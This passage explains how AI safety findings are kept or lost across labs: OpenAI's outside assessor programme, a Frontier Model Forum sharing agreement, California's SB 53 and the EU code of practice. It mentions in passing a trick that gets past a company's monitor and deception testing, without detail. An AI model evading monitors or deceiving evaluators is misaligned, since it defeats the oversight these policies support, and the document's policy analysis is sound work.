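Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. The work may therefore add more to OpenAI's internal memory than to the public record.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is one of seven principles the company issued in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay makes sense for a weakness that attackers could use, as long as the assessor can publish afterwards.

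Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. Many safety researchers were disappointed by the programme and told NPR that it fell far short of this promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz was glad that the programme existed and thought the assessors were well chosen, but also wrote that it didn't meet Altman's commitment. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's and hopes for broader access in a follow-up in early 2027.

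Institutional memory depends on how long a visit lasts as well as what the visitor can access. New designers at the weapons laboratories took five years to become useful. Alignment researchers who already know the field need much less time, but in six weeks they would probably learn how well a set of tests works and not how to rebuild it.

### Sharing between companies and duties under law

Companies can also privately share findings that they won't publish. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about weaknesses in AI models, threats from attackers and worrying capabilities. A private warning to another company won't produce bad headlines, which removes one reason to withhold it. If one company closes a safety team, another may still have that team's findings.

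The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't see what the companies have to share or what happens if they don't. Judging by the announced categories, it seems to cover warnings more than methods. One company might tell another that a certain trick gets past its monitor, without explaining how it built the monitor. A university group that wanted to continue the work would get neither the warning nor the explanation.

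Some knowledge spreads between companies without any agreement to share it. The former employee who described the Superalignment team's freedom to publish also said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". This mostly helps people who live near the labs and know the right researchers.

Laws can require companies to disclose information they would rather keep private. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, report on their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers, but doesn't give researchers a right to explain a method to a colleague at another laboratory.

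A company can meet these duties by publishing little more than its conclusions. It might state that it tested a model for deception and judged the risk acceptable, without releasing the test questions, the code or the failed versions of the test. SB 53 also lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

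Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, companies disclose more detail, but mostly to officials. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that accept its safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office reports on how they assessed and reduced the risks of their most capable models, though the public may get only a summary.

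The code also asks companies to keep records of their evaluations and safety measures for ten years after a model goes on sale. These records should describe how the company ran its tests as well as the results, so they come closer to preserving methods than the public reports do. Outside researchers who continue the work would have no right to read them. But a team that knows an official might ask for the records has a reason to write down what it did, and colleagues who take over its work could use them too.
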